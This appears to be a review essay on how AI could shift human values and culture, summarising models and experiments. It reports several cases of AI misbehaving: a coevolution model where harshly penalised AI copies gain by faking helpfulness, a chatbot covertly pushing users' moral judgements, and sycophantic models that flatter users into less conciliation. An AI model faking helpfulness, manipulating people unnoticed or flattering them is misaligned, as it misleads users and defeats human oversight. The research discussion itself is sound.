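*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans select AI systems and AI affects which humans thrive. The AI systems belong to lineages, such as one company's family of models, whose copies share software and infrastructure. A copy can spend a fraction c of its resources on helping humans, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or use all of them to make more copies of itself.

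In each AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and release, there is a probability p that a failure hits the whole lineage. Humans then restore some of the copies. They restore a copy that has helped them with probability s, and one that has not with probability 1 − s. If AI cannot recover by itself and humans offer no other reward, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful copies is

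f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s, the accuracy of human judgement, is above one half, and f, the share of copies that help, stays between 0 and 1. Helping works like insurance, because it is a disadvantage in every normal generation and an advantage after a failure. If the chance of failure is 5% and the disadvantage is 10%, half the copies in a lineage help when human judgement is perfect. The share falls to 38% when humans judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero when they do so less than about 74% of the time. It also falls if AI learns to recover without human help.

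Humans might instead restrict copies they judge unhelpful. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the judges are wrong 10% of the time. If a copy that fails the test loses 30% of its offspring, honest helpers do best. If it loses 90%, copies do best by putting resources into faking helpfulness convincingly, because honest helpers sometimes fail the test by mistake and the penalty is severe.

People therefore select for helpful AI only while they judge it well, and judging takes effort. Lo and Zhao ask what happens if willingness to make the effort is heritable. They divide humans into careful people, who favour AI that has helped, and indiscriminate people, who restore copies at random. The careful people's growth rate minus that of the others is

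κΛfβ − c_T

Here β is the benefit of helpful AI to human population growth, and Λ is how strongly AI affects that growth. κ is the share of the benefit that only careful people receive, and c_T is the cost of being careful. If everyone benefits equally, κ is zero, and careful people always become a smaller share of the population. For example, if being careful lowers their growth rate by 0.02 per generation, they would fall from 90% of the population to 10% in about 220 generations, or 5,500 to 6,600 years. As they became rarer, human judgement would get worse and selection would favour less helpful AI.

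If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on their initial share of the population. Above a critical share, they make AI so helpful that being careful is an advantage, and they spread through the population. Below it, they may disappear.

A separate part of the model covers people's ability to manage without AI. In normal times, being independent of AI reduces a person's offspring by a fraction c_H, but when AI fails, only independent people reproduce. Selection then favours a population in which the share of independent people is p_H/c_H, up to a maximum of 1, where p_H is the chance of such a failure in a human generation. If the chance of failure were 15% and independence reduced offspring by 30%, half the population would stay independent. If better engineering cut the chance of failure to 3%, only a tenth would. More reliable AI would therefore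 lead to a more dependent population, even if every AI system were helpful.

This model comes closer to domestication than the recommender models do, because the population loses an ability when something else provides for it. But the traits involved are vigilance and independence, which could decline without any change in fearfulness or aggression. The model also relies on strong assumptions. Its children always match their parents, whereas estimates of the heritability of personality are around 40%. Nobody has shown that people who check up on AI have fewer children as a result, and a taxpayer-funded agency could do the checking, which would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result and that the parameters are hard to estimate, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

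The result about careful people would also hold if people learned from one another, rather than inherited, the habit of checking what an AI system has done for them. The same arithmetic would apply, with learners in place of children. The habit could then disappear much faster, because it can spread or die out within a single generation.

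## Change within a lifetime: what experiments on AI users show

People could also lose the habit of checking AI's answers from their own experience, without copying anyone. After a year of good answers from a chatbot, many people would probably check less. In the Price equation, this change falls entirely under the transmission term. It is also the easiest kind of change to study, since researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare them afterwards.

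### How much adults change anyway

Adults change without AI, so a before-and-after difference in AI users means little without a comparison group. In the surveys that Wright and colleagues analysed, the average score on a personality trait moved by about 0.02 SD in a typical year. Individuals move much more than averages do, because some go up while others go down. If r is the correlation between people's scores at two times, and the spread of scores stays the same, individual changes have a standard deviation of

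√(2(1 − r))

For people in their twenties, the correlation between earlier and later scores on values was 0.69 over one four-year period and 0.77 over the next. At those correlations, the standard deviation of individual change is 0.79 and 0.68 of the standard deviation of the scores. A shift of half a standard deviation in a person's values over four years is therefore quite ordinary, although part of it is measurement error.

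Psychologists can also change people's values on purpose. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 25 experiments designed to do this, which had small to medium effects (by convention, about 0.2 to 0.5 SD). Some experiments asked people to analyse their reasons for holding a particular value, and others made them dissatisfied with their present priorities. In one, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. If a conversation with a chatbot changed someone's values for a month, the effect would therefore have a precedent.

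### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who works poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each description, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the behaviour again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating. In the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight descriptions once more.

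The persuasive chatbot had access to the first rating. The chatbot was instructed to bring up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under, if the rating was above 5, and to bring up harms and neglected duties if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was supposed to persuade through questions and comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing.

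Only 26 of the people who returned had received both kinds of persuasion. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 participants, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Their views on punishment changed much less. After the chatbot argued for leniency, they did not want significantly milder punishment, either immediately or two weeks later.

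The participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants did not notice the influence. This evidence is indirect, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing with them.

### Persuasion or drift towards the middle?

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards 5, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Someone may give the manager an 8 because they had a bad day at work. If asked again later, they would probably answer closer to their usual view. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look the same as persuasion in this experiment.

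The neutral chats in the table can't rule it out. They combine high and low first ratings, so the average would stay flat if the high ones fell and the low ones rose. The main statistical test has the same weakness. In the persuasive conversations, it counted any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, whether up or down. In the neutral ones, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so movements towards the middle could cancel out.

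In a supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Immediately after the conversation, the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, while neither neutral group had. The difference was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). So the immediate effect holds up, although the evidence for leniency is borderline.

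The two-week result is less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ones that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but the same pattern could also appear if the chatbot's influence had worn off completely. Suppose a participant would usually rate the manager at 7 but happens to start with 7.5. After a neutral chat, the participant remembers the 7.5 and repeats it, then gives the usual 7 two weeks later. After a persuasive chat, the same participant drops to 7 at once, and still gives 7 two weeks later because that is their usual view, even though the chatbot no longer influences them.

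The corresponding test for the conversations that argued for strictness was not significant (p = 0.12), and the neutral ratings that started below 5 also rose slightly on average.

A fairer test would take persuaded and neutral ratings that started equally high and compare how much they changed between the first rating and the one two weeks later. The supplement doesn't report this comparison. A new experiment could avoid the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random every time, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle. This would be worth doing because an influence that lasted two weeks would be unusually durable. Teng and colleagues point out that when people conform to the opinions of other humans, the effect typically disappears within about three days.

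### A chatbot told to stay neutral

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that has no secret orders to change their minds. Rahman and colleagues studied something closer to this ordinary use. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where they and their partner liked living. Another paid half the household rent and cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but wanted to move out.

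For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values. Only the second round involved AI. 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

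The questionnaire covers four broad groups of values. Openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE), which includes achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which includes care for others, concern relations with other people. The researchers combined them into one score:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

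The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are how many questions there were about each group. Before using the formula, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers, so that people who agree with everything don't distort the result. A score of zero means someone gives personal and social values equal weight. The effect of a chatbot is the change among people who talked to it minus the change among people who only read.

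On average, all four groups leaned slightly toward the social side at the start. After the conversation, personal focus had risen relative to the readers by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a six-point scale. These increases equal 0.37 to 0.51 SD, roughly twenty times the change in an average personality trait over a typical year. Nearly all of the increase came from self-enhancement, as people gave more weight to success. Their uncorrected ratings of caring for others hardly changed.

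In the third round, which involved a new dilemma and no AI, the groups that had talked to a chatbot differed from the readers by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About a third of this convergence happened because the readers had also moved towards personal values, and the rest because the chatbot groups' scores had fallen. Since the third round took about six minutes, most of the effect seems to have disappeared within minutes. However, the margin of error was about a quarter of a point for each chatbot, so a small effect could have remained.

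It is unclear why the shift happened. Rahman and colleagues suspect that chatbots reflect the priorities of Western, educated populations, which tend to value personal achievement. But the chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the readers did, and thinking longer about someone's career or freedom might be enough to make personal goals seem more important. Nobody in the experiment discussed the dilemma with another person, so we can't tell whether talking to a friend would have had the same effect. Participants reused words and ideas from their own chatbot in their advice, but neither how much they reused nor how much they liked the chatbot explained who shifted more.

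### Why the results differ

The obvious difference is that only one of the chatbots was meant to change people's minds. A persuasive chatbot gives people reasons for a particular conclusion, and they may remember those reasons later. A neutral one may only bring certain considerations to mind for a while.

The two experiments also ended with different tests. Teng and colleagues showed the students in Hong Kong the same eight descriptions again, so a student might simply have remembered deciding that the manager's behaviour wasn't so bad. The students might have judged a new case of favouritism exactly as they would have before the experiment. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions. Two weeks later, their participants might well have repeated their advice about the job in another city, but nobody asked them about it.

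The new cases matter more for judging value drift, because a chatbot that changes someone's verdict on one manager may not have changed what that person values in general. That makes the American experiment the better test, and its effect faded.

The contrast is still weak evidence that directed influence lasts longer than undirected influence, especially because the two-week result may be partly regression to the mean. Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving both kinds of chatbot to people from the same population and testing everyone two weeks later on old and new cases.

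### From one conversation to many

People who use AI every day have hundreds of conversations a year. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for effects of AI that grow stronger, or only appear, as people interact with it for longer. An experiment with a single conversation can't detect these, but it can measure how much of an effect lasts until the next conversation, which is one of the numbers needed to predict them.

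Suppose each daily conversation moves someone by an amount d in the same direction, and a fraction k of the total shift survives until the next day. The shift that remains before each new conversation eventually settles at

kd/(1 − k)

If the immediate effect, d, is 0.05 SD and a tenth of the shift remains after each day, the lasting shift is less than 0.01 SD. If half remains, it is 0.05 SD, and if nine tenths remain, it is 0.45 SD. How quickly the effect fades can therefore matter more than how large it is at first. A conversation that moves someone by half a standard deviation for ten minutes may have no lasting effect, while repeated conversations with a tenth of that effect could add up if it wore off slowly.

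This is a simplification, because people may get used to a chatbot's influence or start to resist it, and the next conversation may push the other way. Some evidence comes from an experiment on loneliness, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. They felt less lonely after talking to it, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

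### Preferring AI to people

The clearest change over a longer period is in whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 981 people who had talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

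| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Every group used AI, but the people who discussed non-personal topics serve as a comparison, and their preferences barely changed. So the personal content of the conversations, rather than daily chatbot use itself, probably changed people's preferences.

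The table shows a worrying difference between the groups before the month began. Although the researchers had assigned people at random, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group were already willing to choose AI. One possible reason is dropout. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the analysis excluded more than half for missing tasks, surveys or conversations. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting difference, but the people who stayed may also have been the most likely to warm to AI during the month.

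Their shorter experiments produced a similar effect in five minutes. Participants described a recent emotional experience to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Even people who had initially asked for a human became more likely to choose AI after talking to the chatbot.

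Much of this may be ordinary learning. After the conversation, people rated the chatbot as more supportive than they had expected, whereas those who had wanted a human and got one rated the stranger as less supportive than they had expected. Someone who finds a good café will go back to it without any change of character. It is also unclear whether the preference would last, because participants in the 28-day trial answered the final questions while they were still using the chatbot. The trial did not record whom they actually turned to.

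Still, growing comfort with AI is the closest human parallel to the tameness of the Siberian foxes, and the change with the best evidence. Another experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), found that participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions, whichever version they used, and volunteered more information about themselves. The paper doesn't claim that either change caused the other.

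### Loneliness and well-being

If people come to prefer AI, they might also lose interest in one another. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested this by assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives.

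The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third. If the chatbot had any effect, it seems to have briefly increased people's wish for company.

A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 SD, but it would usually miss one smaller than about 0.3 SD. Its result makes a large effect of three weeks with Replika unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one. The researchers also gave their personality test only on the first day, so the experiment can't show whether a trait such as neuroticism changed.

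In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to AI versions of fictional characters, partners and therapists, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Those who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

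These links are small. People whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above average spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 SD in well-being through this route. After the researchers accounted for use at the second survey, use a year earlier had no significant link to later well-being.

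Zhang and colleagues call their results consistent with the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the study can't show that they do. It measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being. Someone who lost a partner between the surveys might have become lonely first and then turned to Character.AI. The study included nobody who had never used the app, and 63% of the original participants did not return. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. A statistical correction can adjust for these differences because the first survey recorded them, but it can't fully adjust for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

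De Freitas makes a similar criticism of earlier research on whether AI replaces human company. Even the strongest studies, a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel, had no comparison group without AI.

### Effects closer to temperament

None of the experiments so far has measured temperament. The closest to a direct test is a 2026 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite. After people talked to a chatbot, their descriptions of their own personality moved towards the personality it displayed. For example, someone who talked to an outgoing chatbot might describe themselves as more outgoing.

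But a person's self-description can change without the person changing. Someone who has just had a lively conversation can more easily remember being lively. The evidence would be more convincing if friends who knew nothing about the experiment also noticed a difference, or if the person reacted differently to a stressful task. The fox researchers could measure stress hormones and watch whether an animal bit the glove, but studies of AI users rarely include comparable measures.

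An experiment on quarrels measured something closer to behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, which either took their side about as readily as commercial models do or did not. After eight rounds, people with the flattering chatbot were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, with 804 people and invented conflicts, the difference in willingness was 28%.

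The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be why people felt less need to make up. Participants also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains its models on users' approval has a reason to keep the flattery.

The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether the participants apologised later. It also compared two chatbots with each other, so part of the difference could come from the other chatbot making people more conciliatory than they would have been alone. If the effect lasts, it would probably make people a little more stubborn in conflicts, which is nearly the opposite of tameness.

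AI can also influence people who are not asking for advice. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Their own opinions then shifted toward that side. Most did not notice, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. The assistant had more influence when it made suggestions as people typed than when it showed them the same suggestions as fixed text. However, these experiments measured opinions on single issues, and a person can change their mind about one policy without changing their general values.

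### What lasts, and what nobody has measured

The longest-lasting effects so far are on specific beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories, and their belief in those theories fell. This effect lasted much longer than the few-minute shift in values. A good argument can have a lasting effect because people still find it convincing when they think about it again. Nobody has yet shown that AI can change a person's general values or temperament for as long.

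Experiments have had little time to detect such changes. The experiment on general values took about half an hour, and the trials of daily chatbot use described above lasted four weeks at most. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the possible long-term effects but contains no new data. It suggests, for instance, that people who get used to a chatbot that is rarely angry or disappointed may find it harder to tolerate disagreement with humans. Researchers could test this prediction about temperament by measuring how people react to a real argument before and after a year of heavy use.

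The bigger gap is in research on children. The experiments and panel studies described above all recruited adults, or in one case university-age volunteers. Modest correlations between temperament in infancy and adolescence suggest that children's temperament is less settled than adults', so an effect that fades in a thirty-year-old might last in a ten-year-old. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey in which a third of American teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. If researchers began following ten-year-olds today, the children would not turn eighteen until 2034, and by then companies would have replaced the original chatbots many times.

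## How small shifts could spread and accumulate through culture

A habit can survive in a population even if each person keeps it only briefly. Suppose a teenager learns a phrase from a chatbot and stops using it a month later. If two friends have copied it by then, and two more people copy each of them, and so on, the phrase will spread. If each person passes it on to fewer than one other on average, it will die out. The brief effects that researchers have measured in AI users could therefore matter more than they seem, but only if people pass them on before they fade.

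### Cultural selection

Cultural selection favours the phrases, habits and ideas that people most often notice, remember and pass on, whether or not they are useful. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people who receive a theory explore fewer alternatives, even when the theory is inaccurate, so social learning preserves useless theories as well as useful ones.

Technology affected cultural selection long before chatbots. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives the examples of the printing press, which favoured dominant dialects, and spell-checkers, which favour the spellings they recognise.

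Chatbots now write some of the stories and arguments that people read and pass on, and AI-driven feeds help determine which ones reach a large audience. Companies then train new models on text from the web, including text that older models wrote, so a phrase can pass from one model to the next. Rare forms tend to disappear along the way. When Vanmassenhove and colleagues repeatedly trained translation programs on machine output, the French word "présidentes", the feminine plural of "president", vanished.

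### Two opposing pulls

A simple model shows how far such changes could go. Let x be a population's average score on some value, such as how much people care about independence. AI systems favour a point T, while family, peers and institutions favour a point H. Each year the average closes a fraction a of its gap to T and a fraction b of its gap to H:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a(T − xₜ) + b(H − xₜ)

Suppose the average starts at H and a is 0.02. If nothing pulls the other way (b = 0), the gap to T shrinks by 2% each year. After t years, 0.98ᵗ of the gap remains, so half of it closes in about 34 years. If b is 0.06, the average stops a quarter of the way from H to T, because the two pulls balance at a/(a + b) = 0.02/0.08 of the distance.

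However, H may not stay still. Parents and teachers use AI too, and today's teenagers will become parents. Suppose H also closes 2% of its gap to the population's average each year. The average then passes the quarter mark, reaches the halfway point after about 120 years and continues towards T. The table shows how much of the original distance to T the average has covered:

| Years | No counter-pull | Counter-pull towards a fixed H | Counter-pull towards an H that follows the average |
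|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 34 | 50% | 24% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 25% | 46% |

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured a or b. But the table shows why early data may not be enough to predict how far a shift will go. After ten years, a shift that will soon stop looks the same as one that will continue for centuries, and ChatGPT is only four years old. If T were 1 SD from H, the average would move 0.02 SD in the first year, no more than an average personality trait changes in an ordinary year.

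### A different average or a narrower range

The model can also track how far apart people are. Suppose three equally large groups would settle at 3, 5 and 7 on some scale without AI, and that AI supplies a quarter of the total pull, as it does when b is 0.06. The results depend on where AI pulls each group:

| What AI does | Where the groups settle | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
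| Nothing | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Pulls everyone towards 5 | 3.5, 5, 6.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Pulls everyone towards 9 | 4.5, 6, 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Raises everyone by 1 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Pulls the groups towards 1, 5 and 9 | 2.5, 5, 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

People's average values and the variety of their values can change independently. Only a change in the average is value drift. Much of the research on AI and culture measures variety, often under the name "homogenisation", so it can't show whether average values are moving or in which direction.

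Loss of variety still matters because cultural selection depends on differences between people. In the Price equation, the sorting term is zero if everyone has the same score. A population that had lost most of its variety would have fewer alternatives to copy if its values began to cause problems.

### A model of AI and changing norms

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. At every step, each person's values move slightly towards those of the people they know and towards the values that best suit current conditions. Their values also move towards the assistant's record of them. The assistant updates this record gradually, so it pulls people back towards values they held earlier.

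If conditions keep changing at a constant speed, a person's values will trail behind them by

(α + λ)/(λw) steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast people adapt to new conditions. With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the delay is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20. An AI of this kind slows changes in values instead of pushing them in a new direction. Tomašev and colleagues treat the delay as harmful, since their model assumes that people should adapt to whatever conditions arise. But they acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people when a society is changing for the worse, for example by eroding human rights.

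The paper also proves that everyone ends up with the same values, at the average of what would have suited each of them, if conditions have stopped changing, people who know each other influence each other equally, and this social influence grows without limit. Social pressure alone causes this loss of variety, because once conditions are stable, every AI assistant eventually has an accurate record of its user and stops shifting that user's values. The population's average doesn't change. In a variant where people ignore anyone whose values are too different from theirs, the population can instead split into separate clusters.

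An extension in the appendix is closer to the two-pull model. It adds a fixed set of values, chosen by the AI's developer, that every assistant partly follows. The resulting pull on users has strength αc/(λ + c), where c is how strongly the assistant follows these values. If c is 0.1 and the other settings keep their defaults, this pull is 0.05, as strong as people's own tendency to adapt. Two groups whose circumstances suit values of +1 and −1 would then settle at +0.5 and −0.5 if the developer's values were at 0, even if the groups never met. If the developer's values were at +1, the same equations would put the groups at +1 and 0, raising the overall average from 0 to 0.5.

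Institutions can also follow their citizens, much as H follows the average in the two-pull model. In that case, the personal assistants slow both institutions and people. The simulated population has no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues consider the model reasonable only for periods within a single generation.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People and AI systems could also lead each other into error. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop that begins when users tell a chatbot what they think. The company trains the next version on these conversations, and the new version repeats the users' opinions to them. Users who take this as independent confirmation are counting the same evidence twice. Each turn of the loop makes everyone more confident without adding new evidence.

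In the mathematical version, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number from imperfect measurements. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Everyone eventually finds the right answer if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, but they become ever more certain of a wrong one if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this false certainty.

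An AI that learns from more people would normally give each of them less weight, so a chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily meet this condition. If λ₁ falls to 1/(N − 1), lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues likewise note that the condition may not hold in very large groups, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

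The team also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had clustered near one end of the scale, reducing their variety and shifting their average. But the simulated people never saw new evidence or talked to one another, and their instructions specified how much to trust the expert. All were copies of the same model, whose own leanings may have determined which end they moved towards.

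Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through one website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Messages to GPT-4 became less varied over time, while those to GPT-3.5 became more varied. The clearest pattern was that the trend in variety turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, at all three switches with enough data.

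This might have happened because different people were using the website after each switch, so the team followed the most active 1% of users and tested for the same effect in six ways. All six results pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why" variety fell. A new version might have been better at particular tasks, so people used it for those tasks more often. Exams or elections might have changed what people asked about at the same time. The messages also show what people wanted from a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Above all, the tests don't show that the new versions had learned opinions from earlier users, which the loop requires. The team suggests a stronger test, in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for a random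 group of people.

### Could culture come to suit AI instead of people?

Until recently, an idea could survive only if people passed it on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on people kept culture roughly in line with human interests. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful customs spread too, but one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

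AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise without a person involved at each step. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if much of culture passes between AI systems, selection will favour whatever AI can easily understand and transmit. A destructive ideology could then outlast the people it harmed. AI could also try out new cultural variants much faster than people can, leaving people less time to learn which ones are dangerous.

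An early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to another through the web is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Some unrelated models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. However, human interest and decisions still largely determined whether the pattern spread. Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it from reappearing.

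People would also have to keep learning from the culture that AI favours for their values to change in this way. If AI systems mostly exchanged text that nobody read, culture might become less human without making anyone more timid or less independent.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on AI. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's "superpower" and says that "we broke it". *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a listener's outline of a 2024 talk, sets out the reasoning. Evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. But over the past couple of centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war have declined. Most change now happens within these few large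 cultures, with little competition between them to remove mistakes.

Very long working hours might bring people status while leaving them too little time to raise children. The habit could keep spreading within one culture, because ambitious people copy those with high status. If there were many cultures, those without the habit might grow while the others shrank. If billions of people took advice from the same few chatbots, there would be even fewer independent cultures.

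Derex and colleagues' finding that useless theories survive supports part of this argument, since it suggests that learning from others doesn't reliably weed out mistakes. Showing that competition between cultures used to weed them out is much harder. Famine and war also destroyed societies for reasons unrelated to their values, such as drought or a stronger neighbour. Even if Hanson is right that values are becoming less adaptive, they could be changing in many directions at once, so the argument gives no reason to expect any particular shift in temperament.

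### Are writing and speech converging?

Most of the evidence on AI and culture concerns language, which is easier to measure than values. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI-generated ideas made individual short stories better but also more alike. In another, writing argumentative essays with a language model reduced variety across authors. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) distinguishes the creativity of one text from the diversity of texts across people. AI could therefore help every writer and still leave readers with less variety to choose from.

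To find out whether the same thing is happening outside experiments, researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and calculate how similar they are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found a serious flaw in this method, which is that some widely used software rates longer texts as more alike regardless of their content. Average similarity was 0.904 when they cut 20,000 Reddit comments to 10 words, and 0.968 when they cut the same comments to 150. This difference is eight times as large as an effect Liu had previously reported as a sign that conservative Reddit users began to converge after late 2022.

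The conservative users' comments became much shorter until 2022, then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. After correcting for length, they found no break in six million Reddit comments when ChatGPT appeared, and no convergence of technical sites in 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

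The corrected Reddit data show that conservative and liberal users became more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In a reanalysis of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories were still 0.29 to 0.50 SD more alike when writers had seen one AI idea. The narrowing in that experiment therefore seems real, but it hasn't appeared on these two platforms, possibly because many people there write without AI.

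Scientific English was also losing variety before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess authors' native languages from their academic writing in English. The programs' scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied. The largest drop coincided with the spread of neural machine translation around 2016, and the further drop after language models arrived was not statistically significant.

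A person can paste a chatbot's words into an essay without adopting them, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that their software had classified as spontaneous. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

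In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. The effect was weak in a broad sample of podcasts, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts. In an accompanying experiment with 496 people, those who played a game with a chatbot that said, for example, "mug" instead of "cup" tended to use its words when they later described new pictures. This suggests how such words spread.

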